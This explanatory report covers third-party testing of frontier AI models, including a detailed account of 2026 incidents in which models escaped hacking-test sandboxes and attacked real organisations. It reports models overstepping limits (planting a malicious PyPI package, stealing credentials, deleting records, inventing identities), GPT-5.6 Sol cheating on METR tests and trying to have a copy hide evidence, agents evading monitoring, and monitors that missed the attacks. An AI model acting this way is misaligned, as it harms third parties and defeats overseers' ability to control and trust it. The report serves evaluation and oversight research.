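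By convention, the person who finds a software flaw sets a deadline for fixing it before it is made public, so that the maintainer can't stall indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for such reports, allows 45. Neither limit is law, and finders often grant extensions.

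When a model test uncovers a software flaw, disclosure involves the AI developer as well as the tester and the software's maintainer. The developer may want to announce the result on launch day, while the maintainer still needs the flaw kept secret. The developer can avoid this conflict by leaving out the product's name and reporting only that its model broke into a database server. If the developer and the maintainer disagree about the date, the outcome depends on the tester's contract, which is usually private.

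AI also makes the old deadlines harder to apply. Maintainers of open-source software often reveal a flaw by publishing the fix before users can install it, and Sol broke out of its restricted environment by using a flaw revealed this way. AI can also find too many flaws for some projects to fix in time. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and patch more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla has paid engineers, but a volunteer project with that many flaws could miss a 90-day deadline for many of them. More time would help the volunteers, but it would also give attackers longer to find the same flaws with a similar model.

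### What the law covers

SecureBio's rules mention the law in one line, which promises to make every effort to comply with it, on the advice of lawyers, and gives export controls as the only example. US export rules cover some technical information as well as goods, and showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. The export rules generally exempt published information, so a hazardous report that a tester keeps private for safety may face more restrictions than a harmless one it posts online. The June 2026 controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have forced a testing firm to take its foreign staff off both models if Anthropic had not suspended the models for everyone.

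Biosafety law mostly covers materials. US rules on "select agents" control who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins and some of their genetic material. They don't cover a chatbot's description of an experiment, so a tester can store written instructions for work it would need federal approval to carry out.

Computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, prohibit access without permission. Testers have permission to attack their own copy of a product or a network they built, but not systems outside the test, which Claude models reached in the three cases that Anthropic found. British law also prohibits supplying a hacking tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a crime, which gives testers another reason not to publish working attack code.

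### Keeping secrets and letting others check

These precautions make a tester's results harder to check. An outsider who can't see the questions, the answers or the individual results has to trust that the test was good.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators always disclose the purpose of a test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It says they should withhold details only where publication could help an attacker or spoil the test, and gives three examples: datasets with dangerous contents, insights from adversarial testing such as jailbreak methods, and test questions that developers could train on.

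UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the post "a case for maximum transparency". That description fits specialist testers only in part, because the three exceptions cover most of what a biology, hacking or jailbreak firm produces. Such a firm would have to be open about its methods but would still keep nearly all its test material private. The institute suggests that a tester with a hazardous dataset should explain how it built and validated the set, and perhaps include invented examples. A tester with a jailbreak should send it securely to the developer or a government institute.

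Testers can be open about uncertainty without compromising safety. In the institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for its accuracy on similar questions. A tester can publish that range without revealing the questions, and readers would then know not to read much into a rival model's score of 87%.

Unlike Canada's institute, the Frontier Model Forum restricts information by default and shares it more widely only when highly confident that this will do no harm. They differ most over elicitation. Canada's institute wants enough detail about prompts and settings for others to repeat a test or judge its relevance, while the Forum would share the techniques only with trusted networks. The Forum concedes that many experts disagree, and suggests publishing the hours spent or the general approach instead.

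Some of the Forum's experts also want more openness when a tester concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a finding involves less sensitive information, and a developer may rely on it to release the model. When a model does cross a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The public would then know least about the most dangerous models, which makes independent review of the full report very important.

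After their review at OpenAI in the summer, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently that it had done so. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much was missing. SecureBio's rules would have required a note on whether redactions changed the conclusions. METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. They expected more transparency in future reviews.

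*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first joint guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping a test's questions or answers private to reduce the risk that models train on them. But it excludes safeguard testing, agent tasks, expert assessments and uplift studies, which make up much of the specialists' work.

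Technical tools may eventually reduce the conflict. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers and evaluators need protection from each other, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. One tool is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer would load the model, the tester would load the questions, and only the score would come out. Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves need everyone involved to be online at the same time, which makes them awkward for long tests. An enclave can't check whether the questions are good, so a qualified outsider, perhaps at a government institute, would still need to read them.

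## The 2026 tests that reached real companies' systems

In the first half of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems while taking hacking tests that Irregular had built. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Irregular and the developers found the first cases in late July, about six months after the earliest break-in.

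Two other cases from that summer had different causes. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. Its prompt named the simulated networks that the models could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet.

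According to OpenAI, the AISI runs began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI counted 19 events outside the scope of the test, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that in the most serious episode, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. AISI found no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself judged the model's behaviour severe.

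### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed early account of what happened in Irregular's tests. Claude models were doing capture-the-flag tasks with their safety training intact, but without the classifiers that Anthropic adds to released models. Every prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, and none specified which systems were off limits.

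One exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular made up the company's name, but it matched a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, says the model also deleted records, which the July account doesn't mention.

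In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software, for its simulated target to install. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to scan them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to reach that company's live database.

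The remaining incident in the July account involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for it elsewhere, scanning roughly 9,000 other machines and breaking into one company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

These three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the gap and a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic hasn't studied this case as closely as the others, but doesn't think it was more severe.

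Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. After a first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, though Anthropic again relied on AI to do most of the reading.

### The other developers, and who told whom

OpenAI's model exploited a basic flaw in a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta was still investigating its own case in August and promised a full report. Google's case came last, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. According to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking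 storm*, the Google models stopped the breach on their own after identifying the website as real.

| Developer | When the break-in happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out | Delay after the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | April at the earliest | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | Not stated | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
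| Meta | Not stated | From Irregular, late July | By 7 August | Less than two weeks |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Its own review, August | 9 September | One to six weeks |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | About seven weeks |

Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's span a longer period. One happened in January, and the research model's written reasoning includes a date in June 2026. The dates of OpenAI's and Meta's cases are therefore uncertain.

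The accounts also differ on who first reported the problem. Constantin's article says Irregular told all four developers. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to look, and that it found its cases itself and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular's own account credits its review and mentions working with an unnamed customer, but Globes reports Irregular as saying that Anthropic discovered the problem first. The dates fit best if Anthropic told Irregular, which then told the other developers.

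The victims found out even later. Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July and had reached two by the end of the month. Neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the malicious package, but nobody connected it to Anthropic at the time. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, reports that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents later correctly linked it to Anthropic, apparently in early August.

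Nobody noticed the incidents sooner partly because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks. Irregular says that it typically runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, and that the incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that this was essentially Irregular's job, and that it should have solved the problem before selling its services.

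### One issue or several?

According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Irregular published its postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August. Irregular's main claim is that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario. It blames human oversight for the company name that matched a real domain.

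The claim holds for the cases that involved that name, including OpenAI's and the one with Opus 4.7, but not for everything Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario, and the models reached the internet by different routes. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, Mythos 5 found credentials that gave it access, and the research model went through its target machines. All three routes existed because somebody had failed to seal the test off, but closing one would not necessarily have closed the others.

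The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, making a similar point: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He also noticed that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: its staff made an oversight, the real domain was too obscure to find, and new domains can appear after a test is built. Irregular proposes checking names again before each run, which would directly address only the last of these.

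The Record also complained that the postmortem doesn't say whether Irregular's victims had been notified, but the current version says Irregular made sure they had been. It doesn't give the total number of incidents. A week before publishing the postmortem, Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

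The postmortem's worst flaw only became clear in September. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks, and Irregular later confirmed that it had told the developers concerned in late July. Confidentiality terms may have stopped Irregular from naming Google, but would hardly have stopped it from saying how many developers were involved.

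### Was it the set-up or the models?

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the three developers that had come forward by 7 August all pointed to a misconfiguration. On this explanation, somebody left the network open by mistake while the prompts said it was closed, so the models took real systems for part of the exercise and attacked them as the exercise required. In July Anthropic largely agreed, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September it had changed its mind about the models' part in them.

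The network was open by mistake, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the open network can't fully explain them, because most runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first review found them in about one in 23,500 runs. The incidents usually involved another factor as well, such as a target that the model couldn't reach.

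The misleading prompts are also undisputed, but Irregular wasn't solely to blame for them. Anthropic says the false statement was in its own evaluation prompt and resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies. It also concedes that both could have checked the connection and reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

The main disagreement is over whether the models were fooled. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued because it wrongly assumed that a reachable company with the right name must be in scope. It hardly ever checked whether it had permission. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

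Mythos 5 is the harder case. Early in its run, its reasoning noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "not okay", then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic tested this conclusion in several ways:

- It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. They judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.
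- It replayed the moment at which the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took out-of-bounds actions about 45% of the time in both conditions.
- It added an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it went looking for a simulated way to do it.

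If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. This is the best evidence that the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. The replays are limited because another model simulated some of the computer's responses and each replay started partway through a run that was already going wrong. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity but considers the results inconclusive.

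AISI found a similar pattern in its own incident. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that Mythos 5 attacked just as often after AISI's researchers told it explicitly that there was a real person on the other side. This is worse than Anthropic's result with an unambiguous statement, though the settings differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, AISI's result makes it harder to blame the false prompt, because its models had permission to use the internet.

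Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. When Anthropic gave the model a way to end the task without penalty, however, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone down. A better-designed exercise could probably have prevented that break-in, even with the same model and the same open network.

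The last step in the argument is that attacking was the assigned task. Irregular adds that the real site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it, and concludes that the incident shows little about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. This is a fair point about capabilities but not about behaviour, since models differed in how readily they went out of bounds. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

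Anthropic also traced some of the difference to its own choices. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the second version, which employees found more usable, and now calls dropping the exercises a mistake. Irregular was therefore responsible, alone or jointly, for the open network, and Anthropic was at least partly responsible for the model's behaviour in using it to attack PyPI.

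### How testers contain models now

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones, and by 31 August it had resumed the external ones under new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these conditions, most of which address a specific failure in Irregular's tests.

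| New condition | What went wrong before |
|---|---|
| Run the test in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet by default, and check it before every evaluation | Nobody had noticed the open connections |
| Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox | Models found the ways out during the test itself |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | The research model's target had shut down, and Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its own |
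| State which targets and actions are in scope | Opus 4.7 assumed that a reachable company was a fair target |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves the scope | Runs continued for 10 to 34 hours of active work |

Anthropic also wants prompts to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the network turns out to be open, the claim gives the model reason to think everything on it is fake, while the instruction still applies.

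Live monitoring is the least proven of these measures. Anthropic tested whether an existing monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact would have caught the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic reports that its newer blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably, but it built them after the incidents and tested them itself. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that developers tightened containment quickly while their ability to detect loss of control lagged behind.

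A sealed network also makes a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. AISI paused its own highest-risk tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most evaluations around 1 October, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests.

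Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and says it is expanding manual review, setting up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions, and agreeing each test's set-up more clearly with customers. It also promised a white paper on best practice but gave no publication date. Woodward objected that Irregular named nobody responsible for the plan and gave outsiders no way to check progress. Irregular doesn't seem to have lost much business over the affair. Shortly before Google's case became public, its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that it had lost no clients.

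On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its third-party testing. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and how testers handle credentials, monitor runs, report incidents and decide when to stop. OpenAI also planned to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers, but it set no date for publishing the results.

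Newer Claude models do better in tests that imitate the incidents. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier Claude models, apart from its sister version Fable 5.2, that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. According to Mowshowitz, its system card also covers the tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries. Anthropic did not test for this before the PyPI incident.

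The legal consequences are unclear. In August, none of the companies would tell Martin whether law enforcement had contacted them or whether any victim was considering legal action. Anthropic also disclosed further cases, which happened outside Irregular's tests and which it described as less serious. In one, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. After these disclosures, the US administration told AI companies to notify those affected and remedy such incidents, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which relays a Bloomberg story.

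METR is investigating all four of Anthropic's incidents under an eight-week agreement, which Anthropic announced in September and the two sides can extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, published on 5 November, was separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

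## How testers' results appear in system cards

Newspapers cover incidents like these, but most readers learn about a specialist's work from a system card. The developer writes the card, so even a passage under the tester's name is usually the developer's account of what the tester found.

### Four forms of reporting

The table sets out the main forms, with an example of each from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

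| Form | Example | What a reader can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named firm with scores | SecureBio's biology tests, Irregular's hacking tests | The firm tested this model and got these figures, which a reader can compare with the firm's own report | Which findings the developer left out |
| A summary in the developer's words | METR's evaluation of how well the model works alone | What the developer takes the main conclusion to be | Whether the tester would agree with the emphasis |
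| An unnamed outside expert or firm | Four private red-teaming organisations | Some outside testing happened | Who did it, how skilled they were, and whether they accept the developer's account |
| A test that a firm built and the developer ran | SecureBio's virology questions | Specialists thought the questions worth asking | Whether the firm would have run or interpreted the test in the same way |

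OpenAI labels the passage on METR "OpenAI's summary" and directs readers to the full report, which is good practice. METR had detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it didn't consider its main measurement robust. Partway through the summary, OpenAI suggests that the cheating may come from better instruction-following and from training the model to persist. Only the word "we" distinguishes this explanation from METR's findings. The summary ends with METR's reassuring judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It omits METR's worry that later models may only learn to hide their faults, although the incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

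OpenAI gives the four unnamed red-teaming organisations one short section. They spent more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, looking for universal jailbreaks. They could see the classifiers' labels and the reasoning of the model that reviews flagged answers, which is deeper access than OpenAI describes for SecureBio or Irregular. OpenAI writes that it mitigated all their findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found, how long each took, or why it withheld their names.

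According to the card's next passage, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more. The two passages are compatible, but a reader who saw only the one about the unnamed organisations would think much better of the safeguards.

As with GPT-6 Astra, the card gives two scores on SecureBio's virology questions. Sol scored 55.5% when OpenAI tested it on 350 questions and 53.5% when SecureBio tested it. SecureBio's published test has 322 questions. The gap between the scores is too small to affect any decision, but OpenAI doesn't explain it or the difference in the number of questions.

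A firm's score in a system card may be published under different terms from a score on the firm's own website. When Gray Swan (2026) announced its public hazard tracker, it contrasted its editorial control over the tracker with the private evaluations it does for AI companies. Readers therefore can't assume that Gray Swan has the same control over its figures in a system card.

### Which results count towards release

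OpenAI used four tests to decide whether the GPT-5.6 models were High in biology and chemistry. One was SecureBio's virology set, which had a threshold of 31%. The models exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests. OpenAI used three more tests to decide whether the models were Critical, including Dyno Therapeutics' test on viral vectors. No model reached the threshold on any of these three. Sol scored 0.529 on Dyno's test, against a threshold of 0.600.

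OpenAI ran all seven tests itself. It mentions external testing as a further input, but it gives no threshold in the section on SecureBio's assessment and doesn't describe any SecureBio finding that would have changed the rating. In the cyberattack chapter, the main evidence against a Critical rating is also an in-house test, and Irregular's results appear in a separate passage without a threshold.

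A specialist's test can therefore have more formal weight when the developer runs it than when the specialist does. One reason is that a threshold needs a fixed test that the developer can repeat on every model. Another is that outside results often arrive days before launch. But this leaves the specialist's independent judgement with no stated role in the rating. Outside testers have a clearer effect on safeguards, because a developer can fix a jailbreak or a missing refusal before release, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

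For both biology and cyberattack, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests that OpenAI used to assess a threshold and for "additional informational assessments". Mowshowitz quotes the outcome, which is that both GPT-6.2 models are Critical for cyberattack and High for biology and chemistry.

### Five developers compared

OpenAI names the most specialists, including SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan in the GPT-6 Astra card. It sometimes leaves testers unnamed, as with the two pandemic scientists who questioned GPT-6.2 Astra.

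Anthropic mostly names firms that built or graded tests it ran itself, such as SecureBio and Deloitte in the Claude Mythos Preview card, or whose methods it borrowed, such as Irregular with SOLVE. In the executive summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and that "external testing" was consistent with this, but it doesn't name the tester or give a result. This ties outside work to a risk decision, but readers can't tell how strongly the testing supported it.

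Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely, called the GPT-5.6 card a light read that lacked much of what Anthropic includes. He was comparing whole cards, and OpenAI probably covers the work of outside specialists better than Anthropic does.

Google DeepMind seldom names its outside assessors. For its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, Google itself ran an early version of SecureBio's virology test. When it launched Gemini 4 Carbon in late 2026, Google publicised its work with the US government on screening and pre-release testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Buyers can learn from this that a government was involved, but not what it found.

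Meta and xAI also publish cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns these documents into trading cards for comparison, includes three from Meta and one from xAI among its 28. SecureBio says both companies cite its tests, but that doesn't show that it tested their models before release. Meta has also used Irregular, and FAR.AI and SecureBio have published their own results for Grok.

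### STREAM and the 2025 scores

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological ability. The group included staff of SecureBio, METR and the AI governance research centre GovAI, and it consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a weak test can score well if the developer describes it fully. It covers only benchmarks, not uplift studies or red-teaming.

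The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance covers which danger the test addresses, what score would raise or remove concern, and an example question.
- Test construction covers the number and type of questions and how people or software graded the answers.
- Elicitation covers the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the methods used to get the best performance.
- Model performance covers average scores, uncertainty and the number of runs.
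- Baseline performance covers how human experts did, or a reason for having no human comparison.
- Interpretation covers the overall conclusion, the evidence that would overturn it, forecasts, the time available for analysis before launch, and any disagreements.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives a report partial credit for meeting the minimum on a criterion and full credit for supplying all or most of the further details. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no more than 23 applied to any test in the October 2025 comparison.

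| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Open-ended questions on faulty lab protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | A set of laboratory benchmarks, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge questions, its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three developers met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. None of them gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion.

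The omissions could change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier version of SecureBio's virology test, with one correct answer per question, and reported that both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. On the stricter version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after the o3 card came out, so the fault was that the card didn't explain what the easier format might hide.

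Google gave no human scores for comparison. When the reviewers added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others. The comparison probably favors the model, because the virology experts had taken the harder version of their test. Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but published no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

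The three people who scored the reports had also helped write STREAM. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most tests separately and by inviting the companies' safety teams to object. Counting criteria also gives every omission the same weight, though leaving out whether safeguards were on is much worse than leaving out a sample question.

### Has reporting improved since?

OpenAI's reporting of its own tests has improved. In the GPT-5.6 card, it used the harder scoring for the virology test, explained that scoring, and gave the experts' average beside the threshold. It also scored refusals both ways on the questions it wrote with Gryphon Scientific. However, OpenAI still gives no sample virology question, and it says laboratory uplift studies might overturn its High rating without specifying what result would. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview by publishing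 the expert ratings that would indicate a model had reached each of its thresholds, although STREAM doesn't cover that kind of test.

OpenAI reports outside tests less fully. It describes SecureBio's assessment of Sol in about 225 words and gives scores without the number of questions, a margin of error or an expert baseline. Testers do collect this information. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio gave a margin of error of 0.3 points on the virology test, from at least ten runs. It also gave a refusal rate for each knowledge test, and for one set of agent tasks it separated refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. By STREAM's standards, OpenAI's card now documents the company's own test better than SecureBio's.

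The biggest improvement is that testers publish more themselves. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, Irregular published a note with no scores and referred readers to four pages of the system card for details. By 2026 Irregular was publishing case studies that were not in the system card.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in two accounts

SecureBio and Irregular both published accounts of their work on Sol. The table compares OpenAI's system card with Irregular's report and the public summary of SecureBio's longer report.

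| Finding | The tester's account | OpenAI's card | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability against GPT-5.5 | "Slightly stronger" | "On-par or slightly stronger" | Softened |
| Flaw in a database server | A read-only user can run commands on the machine with the server's privileges | A read-only user can change and delete any data | Softened |
| Flaw in phones | A malicious app can read, change or delete other apps' files | A malicious app can read other apps' private data | Softened |
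| Escape from a restricted environment | Described as a case study | Absent | Dropped |
| Relevance to misuse | Sol showed abilities relevant to attackers, in tests without its cyber safeguards | Absent | Dropped |
| Weakness on long or urgent tasks | Performance declines | Absent | Dropped |
| Evading DNA-order screening | The helpful-only version set a record; the launch candidate refused | The record only | Partly dropped |
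| Hazardous details in answers | Occasional, with classifiers off | Absent | Dropped |
| Refusal of high-risk biology prompts | 66%, tested after the limited release | Absent from the passage on SecureBio | Left out |
| Help to experts | "Meaningful" | "Substantial" for some, including lab scientists with little computing experience | Strengthened |

OpenAI kept the headline scores. It also kept Irregular's main reservations, that Sol had trouble attacking hardened targets and staying hidden. SecureBio's finding that the screening method would be inconvenient in practice was kept as well.

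The omissions don't all favour OpenAI. It left out the launch candidate's refusal and Irregular's remark about long tasks, both of which would have made Sol look safer. OpenAI's wording on help to experts is also more alarming than SecureBio's public summary, perhaps because OpenAI drew on the full report.

The description of the database flaw is harder to excuse. Running commands on the machine is much more serious than altering data, and Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit the flaw. Concern for users who hadn't yet installed a fix can't explain the difference, because Irregular published the more serious description while warning that some of the flaws might still be present in deployed systems. Neither account identifies the product.

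OpenAI also left unclear which version of the model earned SecureBio's scores. It attributes the highest results to "either" Sol or its helpful-only version and lists scores for the "strongest reported configurations". SecureBio credits three of the record scores to the launch candidate, which is the relevant version for judging the product on sale.

The card includes a useful breakdown of the FrontierCyber challenges that both models attempted. From it, a reader can work out that Sol solved 19 of 197 (9.6%) and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 (5.4%). Chance could produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so "slightly stronger" is a fair description. The counts also let readers catch a trivial error. OpenAI rounded Sol's success rates down to 12% on Medium challenges and 5% on Hard ones, but 10 of 77 and 4 of 67 round to 13% and 6%.

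The testers' reports aren't neutral either. Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to security, and SecureBio looks forward to working with more developers. Reading both the system card and the tester's report is still better than reading only one, because a reader can use the differences between them to decide what to ask about.

### Reasons for brevity

Developers' strongest reason for omitting information is that it could help an attacker. OpenAI says its public account of Sol's safeguards summarizes an internal report that contains details attackers could use. It also shared four scenarios about new biological threats only with selected outsiders. But the risk of helping attackers doesn't justify omitting the number of questions, the margin of error or the dates of testing.

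Where secrecy is justified, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. UK AISI would have been well placed to provide such a statement on Sol's safeguards, because OpenAI had already shown it the exact wording of its policies and the monitor's reasoning.

Developers are justified in withholding a full test set because models may train on published questions. But they could publish a single sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, which would have little downside and give readers a lot of information.

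Lack of space is a poor excuse, since the GPT-6 Astra card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems, and a developer can link to a tester's report in one line. OpenAI did this for METR but mentions no separate reports in its passages on SecureBio and Irregular, though either firm may have published one after the card came out.

McCaslin and colleagues describe several teams working to commercial deadlines, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. Time pressure explains a thin system card on launch day, but a developer can add to the card afterwards. OpenAI added results from its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, 25 days after publishing it, and could have added SecureBio's 66% refusal score in the same way.

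## Who pays the testers, and what payment does to independence

Readers who compare a system card with the tester's own report also need to know who paid for the test, because the model's developer is often the tester's customer. Huo reports that outside evaluators face a power imbalance with AI companies and potential conflicts of interest. Some critics go further and argue that no tester can be independent of a company that pays it.

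### Where the money comes from

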